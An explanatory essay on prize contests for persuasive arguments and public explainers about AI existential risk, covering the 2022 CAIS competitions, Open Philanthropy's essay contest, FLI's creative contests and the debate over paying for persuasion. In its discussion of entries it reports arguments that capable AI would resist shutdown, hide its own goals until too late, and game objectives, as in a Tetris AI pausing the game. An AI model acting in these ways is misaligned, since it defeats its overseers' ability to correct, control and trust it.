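# Contests for persuasive arguments and public explanations of AI risk

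## What are these contests, and why were they held?

Since 2022, several organisations concerned about advanced artificial intelligence have offered cash prizes for work that communicates their concerns to people outside the field. Some asked for a sentence or a paragraph, others for essays, films, comics, video games or short stories. Most contests started from the premise that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity as a whole, and asked entrants to explain this to people who had never encountered the idea or had dismissed it. Prizes ranged from a few hundred dollars for a good paragraph to $50,000 for an essay.

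### The claim

These contests are about AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The worry is mainly about systems more capable than today's. In its brief for *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), a contest for creative work, the Future of Life Institute defined a superintelligent system as one that outperforms even the most expert humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. It argued that people who build agents more capable than themselves in every way should expect to lose control by default.

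The usual argument that people could lose control of AI depends on more than the AI's ability. An entrant in the first 2022 competition set out the steps in a comment under its announcement, *[$20K In Prizes] AI Safety Arguments Competition*. Companies and governments have reason to build systems that carry out plans in the world to achieve a goal. Having resources, staying switched on and stopping anyone who interferes all help with a great many goals, so a capable system will tend to seek those things whatever its goal is. Developers may fail to give the system the goal they meant, and the failure may do no visible harm until the system is much more capable. Developers in a race may not take enough care to detect the failure.

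People who have studied this argument closely still disagree about how likely its conclusion is. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, ran an essay contest on the question and published the range of views among the staff who judged it. If someone develops, by 2070, AI that can do nearly all valuable work, their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe through loss of control ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Such wide disagreement within one foundation is a reason not to see these contests as publicity for a settled result, as an anti-smoking campaign would be.

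### The organisers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit in San Francisco, organized both of these 2022 contests. Its director, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote the second announcement.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is older, founded in 2014 according to FAD Magazine, an art magazine that reported on the 2024 contest. Namgyal and Hanschke, two University of Bristol students whose team won a prize in an earlier FLI contest, list its other work as research grants, educational outreach and AI policymaking. The contest they entered, the *Worldbuilding Competition*, was related to the ones covered here. The organisers asked teams to imagine desirable futures because they thought the media already supplied more than enough dystopias, and 144 teams took part.

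CAIS announced its contests on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning, where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. People entered the first contest by commenting on the post or filling in a form. Many entrants therefore probably knew the arguments about AI risk already and mostly accepted them, even when they were writing for people who didn't. The organisers were aware of this gap, and for the second contest they defined "publicly understandable" as understandable to someone who had never read a book or technical paper on AI safety, or either forum.

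### What the organisers hoped to change

The organisers of the first competition held it because, they wrote, "it's essential that we convince relevant stakeholders sooner rather than later". They had three groups in mind. Policymakers might lack the technical background to follow the details, and would focus on the consequences for society and which policies could help. Technology executives would know the latest products but not how they work inside, and would read with funding and hiring decisions in mind. Machine-learning researchers knew the technology well and had perhaps heard about existential risk without feeling any need to act on it. The organisers planned to test arguments on each group after the competition and to gather the best in a public collection.

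Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang (2022) gave a fuller account that August in *$20K in bounties for AI safety public materials*. They wrote that "very few" of the technologists, researchers and policymakers who thought about AI "are seriously thinking about AI existential safety". They expected the field to miss out on good research as a result, and to have more trouble getting safety measures into use once researchers had developed them. Newcomers also might have to read whole books or very long series of posts to learn why anyone was worried. A few good short introductions existed, but some were out of date and they did not suit every audience.

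Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had recalled that ten or twelve years earlier people in the field rolled their eyes at the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as a person across the board, and that fewer did so each year. Woodside and colleagues credited the change to better systems and the laboratories' public relations, and reasoned that a deliberate effort to improve public understanding could do the same for safety. This precedent supports them only in part, because people who doubted AGI could see the systems improve, while a public explanation cannot show them a catastrophe that has not happened.

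All of this came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2024 the complaint had changed. In its brief, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that surveys showed the public was already concerned about AI, but objected that public discussion rarely touched on the implications of superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, told FAD Magazine that art and creative approaches were "powerful tools for education". A year later, in the rules for Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest*, the institute asked for work that was based on an essay by Aguirre against building AGI and superintelligence, and that would motivate "action in the real world". The stated aim had shifted from convincing a few influential professions to educating the public, and then to getting people to act.

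### Persuading, explaining and being right

"Convince" and "educate" are different aims, even when one piece of writing serves both. Persuasion aims to move an audience towards a conclusion, and is measured by how far the audience moves. Explanation aims to let the audience understand and test the reasoning, whether or not they then agree. If someone follows the reasoning, finds a step that looks weak and remains unconvinced, the explainer has succeeded but a persuader would have failed.

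An argument is sound, in the broad sense used here, if its premises are true or well supported and they support its conclusion, regardless of how the argument affects people.

The organisers of the first competition offered some specimens of what they called one-liners, memorable statements of 25 words or fewer. One was: "Inventing machines that are smarter than us is playing with fire." A version that tries to explain might run like this:

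> If we give a machine a slightly wrong goal, and it plans better than we do, it may keep us from correcting the mistake, because a correction would stop it from reaching the goal.

This is longer and duller, and much easier to dispute. A reader can ask whether developers would really miss the error in testing, whether machines will pursue goals so single-mindedly, or whether better planning is enough to defeat people who can switch the machines off. The fire metaphor gives the reader no such claims to question, because it conveys recklessness without describing how the harm would happen.

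Another example falls somewhere in between. The organisers adapted a point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, observing that humans decide the fate of gorillas because humans are cleverer, not because they are stronger. This gives a reason and includes a fact that readers can check, but it doesn't explain why a machine's goals would conflict with people's, which is the step that sceptics usually dispute.

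An argument can be sound or unsound whether it is presented as a slogan or as a patient explanation. The organisers promised to reward "effectiveness and epistemic soundness" and ruled out misleading arguments. They had also chosen the conclusion beforehand, since they were looking for sound arguments that AI risk "is real and important".

### What the money was for

A prize for work on AI risk can pay for new arguments, clearer statements of existing ones, or a wider audience for either.

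Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays with "novel considerations" that might change its own staff's estimates in either direction. According to the foundation's list of winners, one of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets do not expect advanced AI within the next thirty years.

The Center for AI Safety's second contest rewarded clearer statements of existing ideas. It asked for explainers, which draw several existing sources together for readers with no background, and excluded original research. (A separate contest that spring covered distillations, which restate a single paper, post or research agenda more clearly.) The Center's first competition also produced mostly restatements. Entrants could submit other people's words if they cited them, and many did, so the comments contain many quotations from Stephen Hawking, I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

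FLI's contests put more of their money towards reaching an audience. In 2025, FLI invited entrants to say who would see their work and through which channels, and it offered some winners an extra $500 or more to promote their entries. It also gave a $30 voucher to anyone who brought in another entrant.

These purposes call for different measures of success. A film with no arguments new to specialists may still be worth funding if many newcomers watch it to the end and come away with an accurate idea of AI risk. An essay that only a dozen foundation employees read could be worth more than the film if it changes where the foundation's grants go.

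| Year | Organiser | Contest | Prize money offered | Format | Mainly paid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety | AI Safety Arguments Competition | $20,000 | Paragraphs and one-liners | Clearer and more convincing statements of known reasons |
| 2022 | Center for AI Safety | Bounty for public explainers | $20,000, at $2,000 each | Writing, video, audio, infographics | Clearer statements of known reasons |
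| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | AI Worldviews Contest | $225,000 | Essays | New reasons |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Superintelligence Imagined | $70,000 | Films, posters, games, stories and other media | Wider reach |
| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Keep The Future Human contest | $100,000 or more | Digital media of any kind | Wider reach, and action |

On these figures Open Philanthropy alone offered about as much for new reasons as the other four contests offered together.

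### Why a prize and not a commission or a grant

Any of these organisers could have commissioned the work instead. Someone who commissions a film chooses the film-maker, agrees on the content and pays the fee even if the result is disappointing. A grant-maker chooses a proposal and pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. With a prize, the funder pays only for a result and need not decide in advance who can produce it or how, according to *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a report by the think tank Rethink Priorities. The report cites a rule of thumb from the policy literature that prizes suit cases where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. The search for a good short argument fits the second condition, because nobody knew beforehand which sentence would make a minister or an engineer stop and think, or who would write it. It doesn't fit the first, because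 "convincing" is a much vaguer goal than a flight into space, and the organisers had to rely on a panel's judgement instead of a measurement.

Contests appeal to funders because they are cheap. CAIS received over 800 submissions for its first $20,000, or about $25 each. Entrants who don't win go unpaid for their time, which may be a few minutes for a one-liner but can be months for a film. Superintelligence Imagined drew more than 180 entries and awarded money to six. An 80-minute animated film and a video game by a team of seven received honourable mentions but no money.

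A research digest by Challenge Works (2026), an organisation that designs and runs prizes, describes a model that the economist Brian Wright published in 1983. In it, rivals for a single reward duplicate one another's work and keep their findings secret, and together they can spend more than the winning solution is worth. The 2022 competition avoided this secrecy because entries were mostly public comments and the organisers invited people to improve on each other's, whereas FLI forbade entrants to publish before the results. Duplication is also useful when the funder wants a few exceptional pieces. The Rethink Priorities researchers found that a smaller field tries harder but is less likely to produce a particularly good solution. In Wright's model, however, a contract is better when the work is predictable, and a competent introductory video from an established film-maker seems fairly predictable.

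Evidence from real prizes does little to settle the choice. Rethink Priorities found only one study that established a causal effect of prizes set up in advance on the amount of innovation. That study counted patents in nineteenth- and early twentieth-century England, so it is weak evidence about prizes for persuasive writing.

Judging criteria matter more in a contest than in a commission, because a client can ask for changes to a draft, while contest entrants work alone towards whatever the rules reward. Challenge Works cites a 2018 model by Alberto Galasso and two colleagues in which inventors who need only hit a measurable target have good reason to neglect qualities the rules leave out, such as ease of use. The economists' remedy is to let the winner keep the patent, so that buyers reward those qualities later. That remedy has no obvious counterpart for arguments. Winners of the 2022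 competition gave their entries to the public domain. Even an author who keeps the rights has no market that pays extra if the claims turn out to be true, so no later customer has a financial reason to look for flaws the judges missed.

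## How did the 2022 AI Safety Arguments Competition work, and what did it select?

The organisers announced the first competition in spring 2022 and accepted entries until 11:59 pm Pacific time on 27 May. People could submit as many paragraphs or one-liners as they liked, each in a separate comment. In the EA Forum version of the announcement, *AI Safety Arguments Competition*, the organisers said they planned to divide the $20,000 among roughly 20 to 40 winning entries, an average of $500 to $1,000 each. They added that someone with several great entries could win a good fraction of the total.

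Paragraph entries could be any length. They were meant to explain AI existential risk in an "intuitive and compelling" way and to improve on an existing collection of such paragraphs. One-liners, limited to 25 words, could argue for the risk, answer a misconception about it, or just be an evocative phrase or a slogan. The organisers did not want arguments for particular technical approaches to safety.

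Originality counted for little. When an entrant submitted a borrowed line, the organisers might pay its original author as well as the person who had found it. If two entries were extremely similar, the earlier one got the credit by default. This rewarded entrants for finding good lines and posting them quickly, and their notes suggest that much of the material was already in circulation. One admitted to having probably stolen the structure of an argument from somewhere, too long ago to remember. Another, in the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* thread, adapted an analogy about ants without recalling whose it was. Other commenters traced it to Elon Musk, who had talked about road-builders destroying an anthill despite having nothing against ants. Winning entries went into the public domain, but entrants could not give away the rights to someone else's sentence, so the rights to borrowed lines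 presumably stayed with their owners.

The organisers wanted each entry to address at least one of three audiences: policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. They warned that it would be hard to address all three at once. On LessWrong, many entrants named their audience beside the text, and they chose policymakers far more often than the other two. One entrant wrote for cryptocurrency executives, who were not on the list, and answered the common question of why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI by saying that nobody can switch off Bitcoin either. This answer relies on something its audience already believes. But Bitcoin is hard to stop because its network is spread over many independent machines, and an AI that runs only in one company's data centre lacks that protection.

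### What the criteria left open

The organisers did not define "effectiveness", "epistemic soundness" or "misleading". They said they would award prizes based on the first two, "as judged by us", but did not say how they would weigh one against the other.

How judges weigh effectiveness against soundness can change which entry wins. Suppose they score entries from 0 to 10 on each. Entry A gets 9 for effectiveness and 4 for soundness, and entry B gets 6 and 8. If the judges average the scores, B wins by 7 to 6.5. If they instead require at least 4 for soundness and choose the most effective entry that qualifies, A wins. Under the second rule, an entrant gains nothing by making an argument sounder than the minimum. Entrants in 2022 could not tell which rule applied, or whether there was a rule at all.

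"Effectiveness" was vague in another way, because an argument can change people's beliefs, be remembered or get people to act, and a sentence that does one of these may not do the others. Tests on real audiences were due only after the competition, so the judges had to guess what would work on a minister or an engineer.

It is hard to judge whether a slogan is sound, because an evocative phrase has no premises to check. A judge can ask only whether it leaves a false impression, which is the test for misleading arguments. That test is also hard to apply. One entrant, writing for policymakers, observed that DeepMind's website had four pages of blog posts about building AI that solves problems on its own and only two posts about ethics and safeguards. Both counts may have been right, but the number of blog posts is a poor measure of how much safety work a laboratory does, and a policymaker who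 took the comparison as a measure of effort could be misled.

### From more than 800 entries to about 80

The Center for AI Safety published the results on 4 August 2022. Twenty-nine volunteers selected from the submissions, the Center's team then manually reviewed and fact-checked them, and about the top 10% went into a public spreadsheet. The Center said it would divide the prizes among these entries "in varying proportions". There were about 80 winners instead of 20 to 40, so the average prize fell to around $250.

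Each volunteer would have read about 28 entries if every entry got one reader, or about 83 if each got three. The Center did not say who the volunteers were or what instructions they had. Fact checking came after the volunteers made their selection, so it could remove an entry that made a false claim but could not easily rescue a sound but dull one they had passed over. It also suits some entries much better than others. A checker can look up a quotation or a survey figure, but an analogy may mislead without containing a false statement.

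The top 10% is also a less demanding standard than it sounds, because some entries had little to do with the brief. People posted advice on mid-career job changes, a paraphrase of Eminem, and Steve Wozniak's remark about never trusting a computer you can't throw out of a window in the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* thread.

When a reader asked for a list ordered by effectiveness, the Center for AI Safety team replied that it did not have enough data to rank the top 80 or so accurately, though some were certainly better than others. It also doubted that an objective order existed, since so much depended on the audience and the speaker's point. The team had tried sorting the entries by category but gave up because many belonged in several. These are good reasons, and they also show how little anyone knew about the winning arguments' effects when the prizes were awarded. The unequal prizes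 are a little hard to reconcile with this reply. Perhaps the team was confident about only a few standouts, or perhaps it split some prizes between an argument's author and the person who found it.

By August the Center described the competition's main purpose as compiling "a collection of points to riff on in other work". It took the spreadsheet format from Victoria Krakovna's list of examples of specification gaming, in which AI systems follow the letter of their instructions without doing what was intended. Each row in Krakovna's list records something that happened and makes sense alone, but a one-line argument usually needs someone to fill in the missing steps, and the quality of the result depends on whether that person knows them.

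The comment threads contain both winning and losing entries, as people first posted them. They are good evidence of what entrants expected to persuade people, but much weaker evidence of what the judges liked. The entries discussed below come from those threads. One of them probably won, but it is not known whether any of the others did.

### Corporations, apes and viruses

Many entrants explained AI by comparing it with something familiar. One wrote that superhuman intelligences already exist and are called corporations. They produce plenty of good things, but people tell them to do what shareholders want and "the monkey's paw curls", an allusion to the story of a charm that grants wishes in horrible ways. The entrant's worry was the same thing "a thousand times faster". Spelled out, the argument needs at least these premises:

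1. A corporation is an intelligence more capable than any single person.
2. People give it a goal that only roughly matches what they want.
3. In pursuing that goal it does harm they did not intend.
4. An advanced AI would be like a corporation in all these respects.
5. Because it would act much faster, people would be less able to contain the harm.

The first three premises are plausible, and the comparison makes a strange idea feel ordinary. But it omits that a corporation consists of people. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and courts can hold directors to account. An AI without human parts would lack these checks, so the comparison may understate the danger. An obvious objection is that corporations have existed for centuries, doing both harm and good, and humanity has survived them. On its own, the analogy supports regulation much better than it supports a fear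 of extinction. The case for extinction risk therefore depends on the fifth premise, which the entry supports only with the phrase about speed.

The same entrant posted a second version that replaced corporations with governments and shareholders with voters but was otherwise identical. The logic holds for either institution. But a speaker who has both versions can choose whichever institution the listener already distrusts, and a listener who agrees may be agreeing about big business or big government without having thought much about AI.

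Another entrant made much the same point as the organisers' specimen about gorillas, in 27 words, which was slightly too long for a one-liner. The entrant wrote that humans rule the earth because they are smart, that someday they will build something smarter, and that they had then "better make sure it's on our side". The implied premises are that intelligence is what gives humans control, that a smarter machine could take that control away, and that it won't be on the human side unless somebody sees to it. The last premise gets no more support than it did in the gorilla specimen. A critic can also attack the first, on the grounds that individual humans are not very powerful and that the species owes its position to cooperation in large numbers and to knowledge accumulated over many generations. A single clever machine would start with some of that knowledge but would have no others like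 it to cooperate with. A different entrant in the thread made a point that answers this objection, which is that software as capable as a person could be copied onto a million computers. The two entries together make a much better argument than either does alone.

The entrant who wrote the "our side" entry noticed another problem. By "our" they meant humanity, but a reader could take it to mean one group of humans against another, which they said "would be bad". They had never run into this misunderstanding, but they had not talked to politicians either. A minister of defence might well read the entry as an argument for building the machine before a rival country does, which is almost the opposite of what the entrant wanted.

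A third comparison drew on the COVID-19 pandemic, then in its third year. The entrant wrote that exponential processes can overwhelm a way of life without being smarter than anyone, because they grow from a few problems to an emergency before people can react. The entry claimed that AI's power over human life was in the early stages of such growth, and that software might soon be able to escape a laboratory as a virus can. Unlike the previous entry, this one doesn't assume a machine smarter than people, which is the premise newcomers find hardest to accept. But it never says which quantity is growing exponentially, and it overlooks a difference in what causes the growth. Infections multiply because each infected person infects others, whether or not anyone wants them to, whereas AI has improved because companies chose to buy more chips and train larger models, and they could choose otherwise.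 The comparison becomes much closer if AI systems come to spread or improve themselves without anyone deciding that they should, which the entry treats as plausible without arguing for it.

### Doing what people say and doing what they want

Some entrants tried to describe the fault itself. One contrasted most AI research, which builds "machines that do what we say", with alignment research, which is about "machines that do what we want". The line depends on three ideas: instructions never fully capture what people want, a machine that follows the instructions will do damage where the two differ, and most researchers are not working on the difference. The entrant was not sure it worked as a one-liner but had found it a good way to start a conversation. They would then bring up King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, or a very intelligent video-recommendation system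 that optimizes only for clicks.

The conversation doesn't explain why a small difference between what people say and what they want should lead to a large harm. Another entrant explained this by quoting Stuart Russell. If a system is optimizing a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution. For an example with two variables, let *x* be a factory's output and *y* the cleanliness of the river beside it. Suppose that each extra unit of output reduces cleanliness by one unit, so that *x* + *y* = 10, and that neither can fall below zero. A system told to maximize *x* will choose *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, because its objective does not include the river's cleanliness.

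In this explanation, the river suffers because output and cleanliness compete. If they were independent, the system would have no reason to change *y*. The conclusion therefore depends on how many of the things people value compete with a powerful system's goal. Russell allows for this with the words "often" and "may". His sentence is 49 words long, about twice the limit for a one-liner, and readers need to be comfortable with variables to follow it. It would suit machine-learning researchers but probably confuse most politicians.

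One objection to the contrast between saying and wanting is that better AI should close the gap, since more capable systems should be better at working out what people mean and companies have every commercial reason to sell products that do what customers want. An entry in the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* thread agreed that more powerful systems will understand perfectly what people want, but argued that they will pursue goals of their own anyway and hide this until it is too late. This differs from the Midas story, in which a power with no agenda grants a wish literally. Supporting the Midas version requires cases of badly specified goals, while supporting the entry's version requires some reason to think that training produces systems with hidden goals. A speaker who treats the two as the same point will be in trouble when a researcher asks which one is meant.

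One entry had the advantage of describing an event, in which an AI trained to play Tetris paused the game when it was about to lose, because a paused game can never be lost. Readers see at once that the AI followed its instructions but didn't do what anyone intended. To conclude that AI could cause a catastrophe, they must also accept that far more capable systems will fail in similar ways and that their developers won't notice in time. The Tetris example doesn't support that last claim, because the pause was conspicuous and harmless, and developers find and fix that kind of failure.

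### What the experts think

Appeals to authority can be short because a reader who trusts the expert needs no further argument. The most detailed appeal to authority in the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* thread was a passage about a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers. According to the passage, 70% agreed with Russell's broad argument about why advanced AI might pose a risk, 48% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority and 12% wanted less. Half of the researchers put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-term outcome at 5% or more. The passage followed these figures with a question: in how many other fields would the typical leading researcher say such a thing?

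These figures are informative only if the researchers who answered resemble those who did not, and if skill at building AI brings some skill at predicting its effects on the world. The passage does not say how many people answered. A busy respondent who picks "5%" may be giving a considered estimate, or may mean only that they would not rule the outcome out. Even so, the survey is better evidence than one famous person's opinion, because it also includes the people who disagreed.

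Other entrants had different numbers, and a speaker who picked points from the threads could easily have confused them.

| Figure | Whose estimate, according to the entry | Of what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | Half of the researchers in the 2016 survey | An extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | The long term |
| 10–20%, followed by "(?)" | "Experts", on average | Human extinction from unaligned AGI | This century |
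| Around 5% | Crowd forecasts | A catastrophe caused by AI | This century |
| Around 2.5% | Crowd forecasts | Human extinction caused by AI | This century |

The question mark in the second row is the entrant's own. An average and a midpoint can differ a good deal and both be right, since a few answers of 90% will raise the average but hardly move the midpoint. But the entry gives no source, and fact checking is meant to catch claims of this type.

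The crowd forecasts come from one of the more careful entries. It told readers that many people who want to reduce AI risk think a catastrophe is unlikely, then asked how willing they would be to take a random pill from a pile of 100 if five were poison. The five pills match the forecast for a catastrophe, but poison kills whoever takes it, so the forecast for extinction seems a closer match. That would mean two or three pills. Even two would put most people off, so the more accurate version would have been nearly as persuasive. The comparison also assumes that the pill does no good, whereas people build AI because they expect large benefits, and patients accept risky treatments when the expected benefit is large enough.

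Entrants cited or dismissed expert opinion depending on which helped their case. Two of them invoked a maxim by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, that a distinguished scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible and very probably wrong to call it impossible. One applied it to Russell, who thinks superintelligent AI is possible, and concluded that Clarke would advise people to listen to him. By this maxim, both experts who expect superintelligence and experts who doubt it count as evidence for it. Another entrant reminded policymakers that *The New York Times* had predicted heavier-than-air flight was one to ten million years away less than ten weeks before it happened. Another told them that expecting today's machine-learning researchers to understand AGI was like expecting a local mechanic to design a better engine. If that is true, the 2016 survey polled people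 who can't be expected to understand AGI. No single entrant contradicted themselves here, but someone who used both the survey and the mechanic comparison from the collection in one speech would.

The probable winner also belongs in this group. The Center for AI Safety noted that a winning submission included Shane Legg's recollection of people rolling their eyes at AGI. In the EA Forum thread, that recollection appears in an entry about the mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during World War II. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would soon leave human intelligence far behind. He said the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The entrant wrote that history had proven Good right,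 because far more people now took his concern seriously, and quoted Legg as an example.

Even if every quotation in the entry is accurate, the reasoning has two faults. First, a concern can become popular without being correct. Second, Legg was saying that people had stopped laughing at the idea that AGI could be built, and someone can accept that idea while dismissing the worry that nobody could control it. The entrant offered a shorter version that dropped the claim about history but kept Legg as evidence of growing concern. If the judges chose this entry unedited, checking the quotations would not have revealed the problem; a reader would have had to ask what Legg's words were evidence for. The judges may also have rewarded the entry for Good's argument without minding the rest, or edited it before publication.

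### What fits into 25 words

The limit leaves room for a complete inference if the reader already accepts its premise. One entry in the *AI Safety Arguments Competition* thread described the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI instructed to make as many paperclips as possible. It then argued, in one 22-word sentence, that the AI can't make paperclips once somebody deactivates it, so people should expect it to resist. A reader can dispute the step from premise to conclusion. The sentence also corrects the common misconception that a machine would need a survival instinct or a grudge to resist shutdown. But it gives no reason to believe that real systems will be like the imaginary one.

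Hedges are among the first things cut when an argument is shortened, and the organisers' example about playing with fire had none. A few weeks after the deadline, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) used the same image for academic readers in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They wrote that there is "some concern" that ever more intelligent systems could eventually become more powerful than people, and that "some say this is like playing with fire" and speculate that it could create existential risks. Hendrycks ran the organisation behind the competition, so the two versions are unlikely to reflect different opinions. The organisers' example has 11 words and the hedged version close to 40, and most of the extra words indicate how certain the claims are.

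A LessWrong commenter gave the fire line to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020, and asked for more in the same style. It wrote nine, including "Machines that are smarter than us could easily become our masters." The commenter thought they were decent. Most of them name a terrible outcome and say that AI could cause it, without explaining how. The form requires very little, which is partly why a program could imitate it so easily in 2022.

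Even a paragraph leaves little room to support an argument. The entry that set out the whole argument for loss of control is a little over 200 words long. At the step that sceptics are most likely to dispute, it says that "there are reasons to think that alignment will be hard", but the only one it mentions is the trouble people were having in making language models safe.

A longer text also makes it easier for readers to find weaknesses in an argument. *The Problem*, a much longer statement of the case, concludes that laboratories are building technology "likely to cause human extinction". Like several of the competition's entrants, it appeals to eminent scientists, but it names them and says what they did. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom it calls the three most cited living scientists in the field, all signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. It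 then reports that Hinton would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure is alarming but well short of "likely", and readers can see the gap because the document includes both the conclusion and the number.

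## Does paying for persuasive arguments work against sound ones?

One of the sharpest critics of the first competition commented under its LessWrong announcement that the project sounded "epistemically absolutely awful", meaning that it was a terrible way to help people reach true beliefs. Others in the thread called him John, and he was almost certainly John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who often posted on the site. He complained that the organisers were offering money for arguments optimized to be convincing rather than true, and for only one side of the case, and that they also wanted one-liners.

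Each of these features can be harmless on its own. A software company that pays for bug reports is also paying for only one side, since nobody earns anything by reporting that the code works. This does no damage because an engineer can check a report by trying to reproduce the bug. In 2022 the organisers were paying for one side of a question that nobody could check this way. Entrants could write paragraphs of any length, but one-liners were limited to 25 words, which left little room to show any reasoning.

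Wentworth did not ask anyone to take the post down, and he granted from the start that the contest was plausibly worth holding. When another commenter asked why the site shouldn't permit it, he explained that people who do something worthwhile with real drawbacks should expect complaints and then go ahead, so that nobody does such things lightly. He called this a "complaint-tax". Part of the appeal was that he could complain without working out whether the contest was good overall. He suspected that the organisers could have kept most of the benefit by asking for fast, memorable communication instead of persuasion, but he was far from certain.

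### What the defenders said

An organiser replied that the competition did not accept misleading arguments and was looking for "the subset of sound arguments that are also effective". If the judges could reliably identify such arguments, that would answer most of Wentworth's complaint about convincing rather than true arguments. It would not answer his complaint about one-sidedness, because a collection can mislead even when every item in it is accurate. In *$20K in Prizes AI Safety Arguments Competition*, the EA Forum copy of the announcement, an entrant quoted the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" shortly before other scientists built the atomic bomb. A fact checker would have no reason to reject the quotation. But a reader who wants to know how reliable experts' dismissals are also needs the dismissals that proved right and the alarms that proved false,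 and no entrant had a financial reason to collect those.

Another commenter went further and argued that, since the rules excluded deception, convincing people would be "a pure epistemic gain". That would follow only if people ended up about as confident as the evidence warrants. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe, and an official moves from 1% to 60% after hearing twenty true but one-sided claims. Her error would grow from 9 percentage points to 50.

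Some defenders thought Wentworth had mistaken the purpose of the exercise, which was to spread a truth rather than discover one. One called it public relations. This defence is partly right, since chemistry teachers don't argue for the existence of atoms with each new class. But they can skip that argument because chemists agree, whereas the foundation staff who judged the 2023 essay contest gave estimates of the chance of catastrophe that differed tenfold. The organisers wanted arguments that the risk was "real and important", and the defence is stronger for that conclusion because even someone who puts the chance at 5% can accept it. It is weak for an entry that leaves its audience thinking catastrophe is likely, because there was no agreement on that point.

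Another commenter defended the contest by saying that all movements have people working full time on slogans once they have decided what they believe, and that this case was unusual only because it happened in the open. A critic answered that the same reasoning would excuse anything movements commonly do, including driving out dissidents. The critic conceded that this contest was probably not doing much harm, and worried more about the attitude behind the defence. The critic was right that a common practice can still be harmful. But the openness deserved more credit than it got, because anyone could read the brief, most of the entries and the complaint, and so find out how the organisers had chosen the arguments.

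The argument from urgency was that if the world is about to end, if preventing that requires political persuasion, if careful reasoning has failed to persuade and if persuasion for its own sake has a far better record, it is rational to hold the contest and to hold it where people know the arguments best. "We're out of time", another commenter wrote. Nobody in the thread offered evidence for the claims about what had failed and what worked, and the organisers themselves did not yet know which arguments would move policymakers. Urgency also makes mistakes more serious, since a government that draws the wrong lesson has less time to reverse it. And it is no reason to prefer the contest to Wentworth's alternative, which would have taken no longer to run. Some people who talk to politicians about AI have since argued that plain honesty works remarkably well and that too few people have tried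 it.

### Off the front page

LessWrong's moderators decide whether a post appears on the site's front page or only in its author's personal section, where fewer people see it. Front-page posts must be broadly relevant to the site's interests, not be tied to recent events, and aim to explain rather than persuade. The moderators had put the announcement on the front page without much thought, as they had with earlier writing contests.

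Wentworth's comment changed the moderators' minds. One moved the post to the personal section. He acknowledged that the announcement technically asked other people to persuade rather than trying to persuade anyone itself, but he thought the principle obviously applied anyway. A second moderator agreed, and wrote that prizes were an edge case because they don't really meet the criteria but seem to deserve more visibility than a post on a niche topic.

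When someone asked whether the moderators thought it bad for the contest to get more attention, the reply was that they didn't, and that this was just the standard policy. Wentworth saw the decision as part of the penalty people should accept for bad epistemics even when the project is worthwhile, so he didn't take it as a verdict on the contest either. The organisers could evidently manage without the front page, since they still received more than 800 submissions, although nobody knows how many more it would have brought. The norm applied only to where the post appeared, and left the organisers free to pay for whatever they liked.

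### An illustration with invented numbers

Much of the dispute depends on how strongly an argument's appeal correlates with its soundness, and how much weight the judges give to each. A simple model illustrates how these factors interact, using invented numbers that do not describe the 2022 entries.

Suppose every entry has a score for soundness and a score for appeal. Each score follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1, so about two-thirds of entries lie within 1 SD of the average. The correlation between the two scores is *r*. If *r* is positive, appealing entries tend to be sounder, and if it is negative, they tend to be less sound. If the top 10% of entries win, the winners average 1.755 SD above the mean on whichever score the judges used to select them.

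If judges look only at appeal, the winners' average soundness is 1.755 × *r*, because an entry 1 SD above average in appeal is, on average, *r* SD above average in soundness. If judges add the two scores with equal weight, the total has a variance of 2 + 2*r* and a covariance with soundness of 1 + *r*. Its correlation with soundness is therefore √((1 + *r*)/2), and the winners' average soundness is 1.755 times that.

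| Correlation between appeal and soundness | Winners' soundness if judged on appeal alone | Winners' soundness if judged on both equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.35 SD | +1.36 SD |
| 0 | 0 | +1.24 SD |
| −0.3 | −0.53 SD | +1.04 SD |

So a contest that pays for appeal alone need not select bad arguments. With a correlation of 0.2 between appeal and soundness, the winners would be slightly sounder than the average entry, and they would be worse than a random draw only if the correlation were negative. Giving soundness equal weight makes a much bigger difference than the correlation does, and it reduces the winners' average appeal less than one might expect, from 1.755 to 1.36 SD with the positive correlation and to 1.04 with the negative one. On these assumptions, the organisers had a good answer to Wentworth if they gave soundness substantial weight, but outsiders couldn't tell whether they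 did, because the organisers never said how they weighed it.

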